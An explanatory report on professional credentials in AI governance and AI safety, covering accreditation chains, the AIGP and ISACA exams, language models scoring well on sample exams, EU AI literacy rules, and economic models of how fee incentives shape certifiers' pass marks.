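# How the incentives of certifying bodies shape AI governance and AI safety credentials

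## What a professional credential is and who vouches for it

A professional credential is an organisation's record that a named person has met a requirement, such as passing an exam, finishing a course or obtaining legal permission to do a job. Private associations and companies now sell credentials to people who govern, audit or secure artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a line of work with no licence and no settled body of knowledge.

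A certifying body examines people and grants, renews and withdraws a credential. Many certifying bodies are funded partly by fees from the people they examine. They have a reason to keep exams strict, because a credential's reputation makes it worth buying, but also a reason to make them easier, because that may attract more buyers. How far an employer can rely on an AI governance credential depends on which incentive has more influence on the certifying body, and on whether outsiders can tell.

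### Certification, certificate, licence, accreditation

Certification of a person is a voluntary, time-limited statement by a third party that someone has met set requirements, usually by examination. It is meant to establish competence, which ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, defines as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". In its brochure *Accredited Certification for Persons and Benefits Explained*, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for years the worldwide network of accreditors, distinguishes competence from qualification, which is the education, training and work experience a person can document. By the IAF's reading, an organisation that rewards people for attending a course or for years in a job is not certifying them.

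Someone who attends a course gets a certificate of completion. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits issuers of certifications under ISO/IEC 17024 and issuers of certificates under ANSI/ASTM E2659. One company can sell both. PECB's *Accreditations and Affiliations* lists both types of accreditation for PECB, so an employer cannot tell from the seller's name which kind of credential an applicant holds.

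A licence is legal permission to do work that is forbidden without it. Nobody needs one to write an AI policy or audit a model. The law can also give a certificate much of the force of a licence. Under the EU's pressure equipment directive, people who make permanent welds must have approval, and one way to get it is certification by a recognised third party, according to the Irish National Accreditation Board's *ISO/IEC 17024 Conformity Assessment*. No comparable rule makes an AI governance credential a condition of work.

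Accreditation applies to the certifying body, not the worker. It is an outside body's finding that the certifying body meets a standard for running a given scheme. A scheme is the set of rules for one credential, covering what is on the exam, how it is tested, and who may apply.

| | Who grants it | What the holder has shown | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A certifying body, usually private | Competence, usually in an exam, with periodic renewal | The person may still work, but may lose out to applicants who have it |
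| Certificate of completion | A course provider | That they finished the course and met its learning goals | The person may still work |
| Licence | The state, or a body acting under law | Whatever the law demands | Doing the work is illegal |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | That a certifying body runs a scheme to the standard | The certifying body may still sell the credential, without the accreditor's mark |

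People working in AI often confuse a company's own certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, with a certification held by one of its employees. They also often use "certificate" and "certification" interchangeably. In *ANSI's gold standard goes global*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Hulefeld calls the association's accredited certifications "certificates".

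### One auditor, followed up the chain

Ana is invented, but the institutions in this example are real. She has audited information security for six years and wants to audit AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and records a company uses to control its AI. She pays €699 to TRECCERT, an international certifying body, and passes a remotely supervised online exam. TRECCERT then certifies that she is competent as an ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor. According to INAB, the original certificate lasts three years under ISO/IEC 17024, after which she must recertify.

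An employer who has never heard of TRECCERT has no reason yet to trust its certificate. The next body up is ANAB, which has accredited this scheme and its sister scheme for Lead Implementers under ISO/IEC 17024, without examining Ana herself. By TRECCERT's account, ANAB's finding covers how the company worked out what the job involves, how it develops and secures the exam, whether its process is impartial, and how it rechecks people later.

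The Global Accreditation Cooperation, or Global ACI, sits above ANAB. It took over the work of the IAF and its laboratory counterpart on 1 January 2026. It manages an arrangement under which accreditors in different countries recognise one another's findings, so an employer in Singapore can give ANAB's mark the same weight as a local accreditor's. The change of name has little practical effect for now. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, the old marks stay valid until an expected end date of 1 January 2029 or later.

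Nobody above TRECCERT has met Ana. Each body in the chain vouches for the one directly below it, so the value of the whole chain depends on the exam at the bottom and how carefully ANAB reviewed it. According to ANAB's *Personnel Certification*, more than 5.2 million people hold a certification from an ANAB-accredited organisation.

Many credentials have no accreditor vouching for them. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four accredited credentials, all in privacy, which ANSI, ANAB's parent, has accredited since 2015. The IAPP's AI credential, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), was not on that list as of June 2026. The AIGP exam may still be good, but employers have the IAPP's word for its quality without an accreditor's finding, which the IAPP's privacy exams do have.

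### What the employer cannot see

Professional credentials and the bodies that vouch for them exist because employers often cannot judge an applicant's expertise themselves. Suppose a bank wants someone to check the risk assessments that its teams write before putting an AI system into use. An applicant talks fluently about bias, security and the EU's AI Act. The bank is hiring because it has no such expert, so the hiring manager cannot easily tell whether the applicant would notice that the test data for a credit model leave out the customers most likely to suffer from an error.

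Employing a reviewer may not show how good they are either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unreviewed system in fifty causes a visible incident within a year, and that a reviewer handles twenty systems. A reviewer who approves all twenty unread still has a chance of 0.98 to the power of 20, about 67%, of finishing the year with no incident. A careful reviewer would do better on average, but a clean record looks the same to the bank in either case. Rarer harms make the problem worse. Some harms never reach the record, such as a loan wrongly refused to someone who never learns why. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it.

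The IAF's brochure argues more generally that the public often cannot judge a professional's competence, and that references from past employers are not always accurate. It recommends accredited certification, which it describes as an accurate depiction of what a person knows and can do. The IAF was an association of accreditors, so that claim deserves some skepticism. The brochure's account of the problem has better support. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of AI assurance (measuring and reporting on whether AI systems are trustworthy), concludes that companies have limited evidence for judging the quality of assurance providers and have to make judgement calls with little guidance.

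*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports a hiring experiment in which candidates with a company certificate in AI skills had a predicted 62% chance of an interview invitation, compared with the 50% expected if recruiters were indifferent to AI skills. Candidates who only said they had AI skills also beat 50%, and the certificate added only slightly to that. The experiment tested AI skills in general, not the judgement of risk, but the credit recruiters gave to unverified claims is still a problem for organisations that sell verification.

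### Who does the work, and how employers choose them

Measures of the occupation depend on what researchers count. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than four million AI-related job postings from 2018 to 2023 and estimates demand at over 100,000 professionals a year with skills in AI ethics and governance. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) searched for responsible-AI terms across 22 countries and found them in 0.9% of AI-related postings, up from almost none in 2019. The work falls into five rough groups, and employers hire for them very differently.

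**Governance and compliance staff** write policies, assess the impact of systems before launch and answer to regulators. Many come from privacy. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) describes companies that first give the work to existing employees and then hire managers with experience in a related field. These people have brought their existing credentials with them. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, collected 1,143 US privacy job postings in the summer of 2025, of which 51% mentioned artificial intelligence. The Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP), the IAPP's best-known privacy credential, appeared 373 times, in roughly a third of the postings. The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), a general security credential, appeared 145 times, and the AIGP appeared 16 times.

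Those 16 mentions are weak evidence of how AI governance employers regard the AIGP, since the researchers selected postings by privacy job titles and would have missed many dedicated AI posts. The mentions may also be preferences rather than requirements. In one 2026 advertisement for a dedicated post, *AI Governance Manager*, PwC requires a bachelor's degree and five years' experience and names no credential.

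**Auditors and assurance providers** check an organisation's AI systems or controls and report on them. Employers do name credentials for these roles, mostly as an advantage, and most of those credentials are older than the AI work. Deloitte's advertisement for an *AI Management Systems Audit Manager* requires training in AI management system audits and five years in information technology or data protection. It lists the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA), the ISO/IEC 27001 Lead Auditor (for information security) or something comparable as preferred. A 2026 advertisement for a *Senior Manager* in AI assurance lists CISA, CISSP and AI-focused certifications as "advantageous".

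**AI security staff** protect models and the systems around them from attack. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses three years of postings from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Information security was among the main skills in 48.7% of the 645 postings from AI companies, compared with 37.1% for research. The board tags skills and not credentials, so these data cannot show how often AI companies ask for a CISSP. Research roles emphasise output. For one 2026 post on AI and security, the Alan Turing Institute asked for publications, open-source tools, or a record of disclosing vulnerabilities or competing in hacking contests.

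**Model evaluators** test what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, and their employers want to watch them work. METR, a leading evaluation group, says on its *Careers* page that it uses some combination of a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. It pays candidates for the tests and the trial. **Technical safety researchers**, who look for ways to make models behave as intended, go through a similar process. In its advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute requires a record of relevant work, such as papers, blog posts or other public contributions, but asks for no certification. Candidates also complete a technical assessment and a research interview.

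In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety most often recommended courses from BlueDot, a training provider, followed by several research and policy fellowships. Several leaders thought that a BlueDot course or fellowship could give a capable applicant enough AI background for a job outside technical research. These employers therefore value a course record mainly as evidence that an applicant has this background, and they judge ability by other means.

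MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, based on 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, suggests that direct collaboration or a strong endorsement from a trusted researcher is better evidence of a candidate's ability than credentials, job interviews or even publications. MATS has an interest in this finding because it runs a fellowship that supplies such evidence, but hiring procedures at METR and the AI Security Institute also support it. Some interviewees wanted fellows to leave with a standard written evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. This would be a kind of credential, issued by someone who had observed the fellow for months and whose own reputation was at stake.

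A work trial requires an employer to have someone who can assess the results. METR's researchers can judge a candidate's evaluation work because they do the same work themselves. A bank hiring its first reviewer of AI risk assessments has no one who can do this. Such employers are common in governance and audit, the fields where job advertisements mention credentials. Demand for certification is therefore probably strongest among the employers least able to tell a demanding exam from an easy one.

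### Why the field's youth matters

A certifying body is supposed to start with a job analysis, a structured study of what people in the job do. INAB's steps are to identify the tasks, then the competence each task needs, then any entry requirements, and then what the exam should contain and how often holders must recertify. This method depends on the job being stable enough to study. For AI assurance, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts and found no coherent set of activities that the term describes. The interviewees agreed that the work draws on technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but disagreed on how to apply it, and even on whether "audit" was a precise regulatory term or convenient shorthand for clients. They also thought that a team does the work best because one person rarely has depth in all three areas, which makes an exam taken by one person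 a poor fit.

Someone also has to write the exam questions and set the pass mark. In a young field, few people have much experience. MATS Research found that technical safety organisations lacked enough senior people to supervise juniors, let alone examine them. Examiners in AI governance presumably come largely from privacy, security and audit, as the managers do, so they may test what carries over from those fields more readily than what is new to AI governance.

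Checking whether an exam picks out good practitioners requires a record of how well they later did their work, and that record is lacking. Wiese and colleagues write that there is "very little empirical understanding of these professionals" and of the skills they truly need. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation spoke to experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices. It reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. The centre still wanted discussion of certification to start early, so that the eventual scheme would fit the standards as they emerged.

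Some of those standards have since been published. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval when the centre wrote, but an examiner can now test Ana against the published text. Auditors of AI management systems are better placed in this respect than people who decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use. Some credentials still lack the evidence they need for accreditation, however. The IAPP writes in its credential listing that its privacy certifications for Canada and Asia are its smallest and "do not have the test data to pursue accreditation". A certifying body needs enough candidates before anyone can study its exam, so it has to attract them before it has that evidence to show.

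## The AI governance credentials on sale and what they test

Certifying bodies have entered the market despite a lack of evidence about which exams work. Since 2024, the IAPP and ISACA, a membership association for people in IT audit, risk and security, have released four AI credentials between them. ISC2, the nonprofit behind the CISSP, is preparing another.

### What is on sale

| Credential | Issuer | On sale from | Who may take the exam | Exam |
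|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) | IAPP, not-for-profit association | March 2024 | Anyone | 100 questions in three hours |
| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | ISACA, membership association | May 2025 | Holders of a credential on ISACA's list | AI governance and risk, AI operations, auditing tools |
| Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) | ISACA | Third quarter of 2025 | Holders of an active CISM or CISSP | 90 questions in three domains |
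| Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) | ISACA | April 2026 | People with IT risk or advisory experience and one of 25 listed credentials | 90 questions in three domains |
| AI security credential, unnamed | ISC2, nonprofit | Beta testing planned for early 2027 | Probably people with some security experience | Not yet written |

ISACA opens its AI exams only to people who already hold another credential. According to ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*, AAISM candidates need the CISSP or the Certified Information Security Manager (CISM), ISACA's own credential for security managers. For the AAIR, ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* names eleven of the 25 qualifying certifications, including several from other issuers. ISACA has also lengthened the list for its audit credential, as it announced in *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*, and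 each addition increases the number of possible buyers.

AAISM relies on an older, general security credential for much of its vetting. Holders have met the requirements for that credential and then passed a 90-question exam on AI. The entry rule does not require them to have secured an AI system.

IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) sets no prerequisites for the exam, yet describes it as a test of "professional competence and experience". IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation. The launch announcement, reprinted in Jacob's *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification* (2024), makes the much larger claim that a holder "can ensure safety and trust in the development and deployment of ethical AI".

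ISC2 announced an AI security credential before deciding what it would cover. *New credential aims to measure AI security skills*, published by the news site Axios in July 2026, reported that ISC2 planned to settle the scope and intended audience over the following five months. ISC2 was recruiting volunteers to define what candidates should know and to write the questions. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Axios that members and employers kept asking for a credential, although ISC2 had already added AI questions to all nine of its existing exams.

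Several smaller programmes compete with these. TRECCERT and PECB, both companies, sell credentials to people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. Groves and colleagues describe BABL AI, an auditing firm, and ForHumanity, a nonprofit, as training and certifying AI auditors under their own programmes. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential, and the engineers' association IEEE certifies both people and products under the name CertifAIEd. These programmes certify different things, so "certified AI auditor" on a CV means little to an employer who doesn't know who issued the credential and on what terms.

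Employers can check accreditation in ANAB's public directory, *ISO/IEC 17024 Personnel Certification Bodies*, which groups certifying bodies by whether they are accredited, are applying or have lost accreditation. Accredited bodies that have asked ANAB to add another scheme appear under a separate heading, because each scheme needs its own accreditation decision.

Sellers do not always make it clear whether a credential is accredited. The IAPP calls itself the first and only association with accredited global certifications in "digital responsibility" and sells the AIGP alongside them, but in September 2026 its list of accredited credentials still did not include the AIGP. The AIGP handbook says that separate groups of experts wrote the course and the exam, to protect the impartiality on which the IAPP's "reputation and accreditation rely". Separating the two groups is good practice, but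 a candidate could easily take that sentence to mean that the AIGP is accredited.

TRECCERT describes its ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 credentials as the first of its kind. The Korea Accreditation Board accredits PECB to certify people, but an employer would have to read the scope on the accreditation certificate to learn which credentials it covers. ISACA does not mention accreditation in its announcement of the AAIR.

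### Inside the AIGP exam

The AIGP has the most open entry and the broadest subject, so it relies more on its exam. Under the 2024 handbook, 85 of the 100 questions count towards the score. Each question has four options and one correct answer, and about 30% of the questions relate to case studies. A board uses statistical analysis to help set the number of correct answers needed to pass, and the IAPP converts that number to 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. Candidates see their scaled score and a breakdown by section.

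In February 2025, less than a year after the exam went on sale, the IAPP cut the exam's domains from seven to four, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. The four domains run from general ideas to practice.

The first domain covers what AI systems are, what harm they can do, principles such as fairness and transparency, and how an organisation divides responsibility for AI systems. Its questions mostly test vocabulary. A short question can hardly test the judgement needed to decide who in a particular company should be able to stop a product launch, because the answer depends on facts about the company that the question has little room to include.

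The second domain covers law and standards. Candidates learn how existing law on privacy, discrimination and intellectual property applies to AI, how the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk, and what frameworks such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommend. This domain suits multiple choice best because the answers are in published texts, but it also goes out of date fastest. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, so some rules that candidates learned from the 2024 text no longer apply.

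Judgement matters more in the third and fourth domains, which cover governing the development and deployment of AI systems respectively. Topics include impact assessments, the origin of training data, testing before release, vendor contracts and monitoring after launch. In an invented example question, a hospital wants to buy a system that ranks patients by urgency, but the vendor will not disclose how it tested the system on older patients. Candidates must choose what the hospital's governance lead should do first: sign and monitor, ask for the test results by age group, commission a new system, or tell patients. Most candidates with some training would choose to ask for the test results.

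The candidate in that example has recognised a good step after someone else found the problem. The reviewer at the bank described earlier had to notice that the test data for a credit model left out the customers most at risk. An exam question can describe those data and list the omission as a possible answer, but a reviewer on the job has to notice it without a prompt, with forty other pages to read. Case studies bring the exam closer to that work, but about 70 of the 100 questions have no case study.

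The exam also doesn't test technical work. A candidate can learn what a bias test or a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave) is for, but the format can't check whether they could design one, run it, or find the flaw in someone else's. Several practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed considered a grounding in data science and statistics critical for assurance work. For generative AI, the study also lists skill in writing test prompts and in checking whether small changes of wording alter the system's answers. Another interviewee wanted people who can "turn legal requirements into technical specifications". A practical exam could test this by giving candidates a law and a system and asking them to write the specifications.

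ISACA's risk exam, the AAIR, has a similar gap, although ISACA publishes its contents in more detail. Governance makes up 37% of the exam, running a risk programme 42%, and the life cycle of AI systems 21%, or about 19 of the 90 questions. Training, testing and validating models is one of four subtopics in the life-cycle domain, so if ISACA divides those 19 questions evenly among the subtopics, about five cover it.

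Most of the AAIR's 23 listed tasks are organisational, such as fitting AI into existing risk registers, monitoring controls and advising on contracts. That focus is defensible for a risk manager who will rely on others to test the models, but an employer hiring someone to challenge those tests learns little from the credential.

People who audit to ISO/IEC 42001 have a narrower task, but Groves and colleagues' interviewees criticised that standard for checking whether a process exists but not how well a company carries it out. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Two competent auditors could therefore reach the same finding about a careful company and a careless one, and examining auditors better would not fix that.

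### Language models take the exams

Language models should do well on an exam if much of it tests knowledge found in published texts. For *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) bought the IAPP's sample exams in April 2025 and gave them to ten models. The models answered one question at a time, without reference material or worked examples. The researchers told each model that it was a certified privacy professional taking a high-stakes exam and should eliminate clearly wrong choices. They dropped one AIGP question that required putting items in order, which left 99.

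Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 93.9% correct. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 92.9% and the larger GPT-5 scored 91.9%. The smallest model, Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored lowest, at 72.7%.

These scores are less certain to pass than the paper suggests, because the IAPP does not publish how many correct answers its passing score of 300 requires. Witherspoon and colleagues call 85% a safe score in one place, give a passing range of 66% to 83% in another, and count 83.3% as a definite pass. Nine of the ten models score above 83.3%, and eight score above 85%, which Claude 3.5 Haiku just misses with 84 of 99. Most of the models would probably pass under any of these estimates. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would presumably do better.

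The sample exam is also easier to prepare for than the live one because the IAPP sells it. Its questions could have been in the models' training data, and the paper reports no check for this. Such exposure might help explain why the models averaged 89% on the AIGP but about 85% on each of three privacy exams. Alternatively, the AIGP sample may have been easier, or its subject better covered in public writing.

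Witherspoon and colleagues also compared how the models ranked on different exams and concluded that AI governance overlaps strongly with privacy law and technical privacy. That would conflict with the IAPP's handbook, which calls responsible AI "largely a discrete domain of knowledge", but the paper's evidence cannot settle the question. The correlation between AIGP and US privacy law scores is about 0.94 when calculated from the paper's score table, but it falls to about 0.73 without the smallest model, which did badly on every exam. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.24 between the privacy management and privacy technology exams, while the same table gives about 0.87.

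An exam that a model can pass may still be a useful test for people. A person who knows the AI Act well enough to pass has usually learned other things along the way, perhaps from months in a compliance team, and passing can be a useful sign of that wider knowledge. A model's score is not evidence of the same knowledge. The study included no human candidates, and Witherspoon and colleagues say that the exams do not cover all the work and judgement the job requires.

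The results do affect the credential's value to an employer. A bank can now ask a model which of its systems the AI Act treats as high-risk and have a lawyer check the answer. The bank still needs someone who notices the missing customers. If models keep making the first kind of knowledge easier to get, an exam that mostly tests it will be a weaker guide to the skills employers are paying for.

Exam security matters more too. The IAPP lets candidates take the AIGP at home under remote supervision, where they could pass by using a hidden phone running one of these models. The credential's reliability then depends as much on the supervision as on the questions. ISACA also allows remote supervision for the AAISM, except in India, mainland China and Hong Kong, where it offers the exam only at test centres.

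### Practitioners on who should certify

Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, held 15 interviews with people doing this work between November 2024 and February 2025. Nearly all participants saw a benefit in some form of certification or accreditation, and many suggested that their own organisation was best placed to provide it. Participants from several organisations suggested the same about setting the standards.

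Those answers are less surprising given that the named participants include the IAPP, the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, and a co-chair of an IEEE committee on AI policy. Fifteen interviews, some of them with sellers of these credentials, cannot measure opinion across the field, but they suggest that no certifying body yet has enough standing for its competitors to defer to it.

Interviewees broadly agreed that governments or national accreditation schemes should back certification in some way, and one proposed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service for the British industry. Groves and colleagues write that without such a trusted body, the industry risks capture by actors whose main motives may lie elsewhere. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who break professional norms. This power would attach consequences to bad work, which an exam alone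 cannot do.

Some interviewees doubted that employers could tell what the credentials meant. One, who had a stake in certification, said that some credentials imply a capability and others "just look nice", and that it is hard to tell which are which. Another said that many people already doing the work don't need one.

If few experienced people take a credential, holding it can become a sign of inexperience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people apply for a post and 40 of them are experienced. One in ten of the experienced applicants holds the credential, as do half of the 60 newcomers. Only 4 of the 34 holders are then experienced (about 12%), compared with 36 of the 66 applicants without it (about 55%). An employer who used the credential as a filter would reject 36 of the 40 experienced applicants, even if the exam were hard and fair. ISACA's entry rules make this less likely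 for its credentials because they keep beginners out, but the AIGP has no such rules.

The interviewees also worried that a general credential in AI assurance may not prepare its holder to judge systems in fields such as medicine or finance, which have their own rules. Groves and colleagues think the worse danger is a holder who believes they are prepared and approves a system that is unsafe in that field. The study recommends separate, narrower tracks, but narrow credentials go out of date quickly. One interviewee estimated that the overlap between methods for evaluating generative models and methods for evaluating AI agents, which take actions on their own, is only about a fifth. A certifying body that wrote an exam on generative models in 2024 would have needed to write a mostly new one for agents soon after.

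### What the law asks for

Practitioners largely disagree about which credential counts. A legal requirement could settle the question, but the main candidate so far, the EU AI Act's AI literacy duty, does not.

Article 4 of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It concerns the skills and knowledge of staff who operate AI systems, and it covers both providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them. The original text, set out in the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, required companies to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. That wording could have helped credential sellers, since a company that must reach a sufficient level wants proof that it has.

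The EU has since weakened the duty. An amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, requires companies to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level for any individual. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort without promising an outcome, and distinguishes it from a purely voluntary model.

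Companies' AI literacy measures need not involve a credential. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German federal regulator, states that companies need no standardised training, external certification or AI officer. They can train staff internally, and the guidance points them to free courses. Before the amendment, the Commission had also told companies that they did not have to issue training certificates, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reported.

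Companies still have a modest legal reason to buy training. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that they document the steps they have taken, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results. A certificate would be one such record, but an attendance list from an internal workshop would also serve and cost much less.

Laws that require audits of AI systems do not necessarily create demand for credentials. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit. It specifies that bias be measured with a ratio that compares outcomes between groups, but it does not require the auditor to hold any credential. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed still credited such laws with making assurance work more routine, so regulation can increase the number of auditors without specifying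 how they must prove their ability.

The amended Article 4 instructs the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, to adopt recommendations on AI literacy that include common objectives and take European competence frameworks into account. Course providers could build their syllabuses around those objectives and advertise the match, but employers would still decide whether to buy a credential.

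## When a certifying body gains by lowering its standard

Candidates buy an AI governance credential only if they expect it to help them get hired or paid more. By setting the pass mark, a certifying body decides how many people can buy the credential and how much it is worth to them. Economists have modelled this decision for decades, usually for the certification of goods rather than people. In some models the certifying body earns most from an exam that nearly everyone passes, and in others it earns more by being strict.

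### Hidden quality and the cost of a signal

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should change hands. But buyers can see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75. At every other price, too, buyers value the average car at no more than three quarters of the price, so no car sells.

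A bank hiring its first reviewer of AI risk assessments has a milder version of this problem. If it offers every applicant the rate for an average reviewer, it loses good ones to employers who can recognise them. Akerlof listed certification among the institutions that arise to solve the problem, along with high school diplomas and even the Nobel Prize. He also warned that private solutions can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

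*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) points out that a credential separates people only if the able ones find it easier to get. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart, but pays 2 to anyone with a set level of education and 1 to everybody else. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. If the employer requires 1.5 units, the less productive applicants don't get them, because they would spend 1.5 for a raise of 1, while the more productive ones spend 0.75 and qualify. If the requirement falls to 0.8, everyone meets it, and employers learn from experience that it no longer separates the two groups.

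Applicants learn nothing from education in this example, but employers can still use it to identify the productive ones, so a credential could be useful even if its holders learned nothing from the syllabus. The example also shows that a standard can be needlessly high. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 only adds to the burden on the productive ones.

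Leland showed in 1979 that a minimum standard can improve a market where quality is hidden, but that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high, probably in part because practitioners gain when fewer people may compete with them. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society, but rejected the conclusion that such markets generally supply too little quality. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, found that licensing and certification both tend to help buyers who value quality highly at the expense of those who do not. By that reasoning, a bank with risky credit models would gain from a strict AI credential, while a small firm that wants someone to write a chatbot policy might only pay more for the same policy.

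Practitioners who already hold a credential have reason to want a hard exam, but the organisation that sells the exam loses a sale with each person it turns away.

### The most profitable pass mark

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier who can discover the quality of what people are selling and choose how much to reveal. In the markets Lizzeri analysed, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Buyers learn very little, yet the certifier can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

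Suppose 100 candidates have abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and employers pay people with and without a credential the average ability of their group. If the pass mark is s, people with the credential earn (100 + s)/2 and people without it earn s/2. The difference is always 50, so the certifying body can charge 50 at any pass mark, and it sells the most credentials at the lowest one.

| Pass mark | People certified | Pay with the credential | Pay without it | Fee income |
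|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 70 | 65 | 15 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 90 | 55 | 5 | 4,500 |
| 1 | 99 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 4,950 |

Lowering the pass mark makes the credential less impressive, and holders' pay falls from 80 to 50.5. Everyone else's pay falls by the same amount, so candidates still pay the fee of 50, because employers would otherwise take them for the worst. After the fee, each holder at the bottom of the table keeps 0.5, whereas employers would have paid everyone 50 without an exam. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, show that a certificate containing no information can have the same effect. The certifier takes everything the sellers would have earned, and the market produces no more than it would without a certifier.

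The certifying body earns most by setting the lowest pass mark, whatever the spread of ability. Suppose a share q of candidates is certified, holders have an average ability of C, and everyone else has an average of U. The fee is C − U, so income per candidate is q(C − U). The average of all candidates, M, equals qC + (1 − q)U, so q(C − U) = M − U. Since M doesn't depend on the pass mark, income is highest when U is lowest, which happens at the lowest pass mark. The even spread of ability only keeps the fee at 50 for every pass mark.

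The example also assumes a single certifying body, employers who know the pass mark, and candidates whose ability is fixed, but preparing for an exam can raise ability. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality and found that a certifier leads them to raise it, though not as far as they would if buyers could see everything. For AI governance, this is the most direct argument that even a self-interested certifying body does some good. A candidate who studies the EU AI Act for 30 hours learns more about it, regardless of who profits from the exam. Lizzeri's result also depends on an examiner who observes quality directly. Corrao finds that a certifier relying on what the examined party reports does best by disclosing much more, which leaves that party some of the gain.

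For a new credential, the example's more important assumption is that everyone who can pass takes the exam, which leads employers to treat a missing credential as proof of failure. Few employers would draw that conclusion in AI governance, where many experienced people hold no AI credential. Suppose half the people at every level of ability ignore the exam. Employers then pay people without the credential nearly as much as the average, and at a pass mark of 1 the difference in pay between people with and without it shrinks from 50 to about 1. The certifying body therefore earns almost nothing from an easy exam, and its most profitable pass mark rises to about 41.

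The most profitable pass mark falls as the credential spreads. It is about 24 if 90% of people take part and about 9 if 99% do. By this reasoning, a certifying body has most reason to be strict while it is still persuading employers to value the credential. It gains from lowering its standard once employers have started to ask why an applicant lacks the credential.

### Retake fees favour a harder exam

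Candidates who fail an exam often pay to retake it. If they pass each attempt with probability p and keep trying until they pass, they need 1/p attempts on average. The first attempt costs F and each retake costs r, so they pay F + r(1 − p)/p on average. The certifying body therefore earns more per candidate from a harder exam, provided r is more than the cost of supervising a retake.

The table uses invented fees of 600 for a first attempt and 400 for a retake. Its last two columns assume that half of those who fail give up each time, rather than that everyone tries again.

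| Chance of passing each attempt | Average paid if everyone persists | Average paid if half of those who fail give up | Share certified if half of those who fail give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 700 | 644 | 89% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 733 | 67% |
| 25% | 1,800 | 840 | 40% |

A harder exam also deters people from applying. If every candidate retakes the exam until they pass, a certifying body could cut the chance of passing from 80% to 50% and still earn as much with 30% fewer candidates. If some candidates give up after failing, it could lose only about 12% of them before earning less. Both calculations assume that the chance of passing is the same for every attempt and every candidate. In practice, people learn from failing, and those least likely to pass are the most likely not to apply.

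Renewal income reduces the gain from failing people. Many credentials require a recurring maintenance fee to stay active, and only people who pass the exam will pay it. With the invented fees above, and if half of those who fail give up, the easy exam is more profitable once each holder brings in more than 400 in renewals over the life of the credential. A certifying body that depends on renewals therefore has a stronger reason to pass people than one that depends on exam fees.

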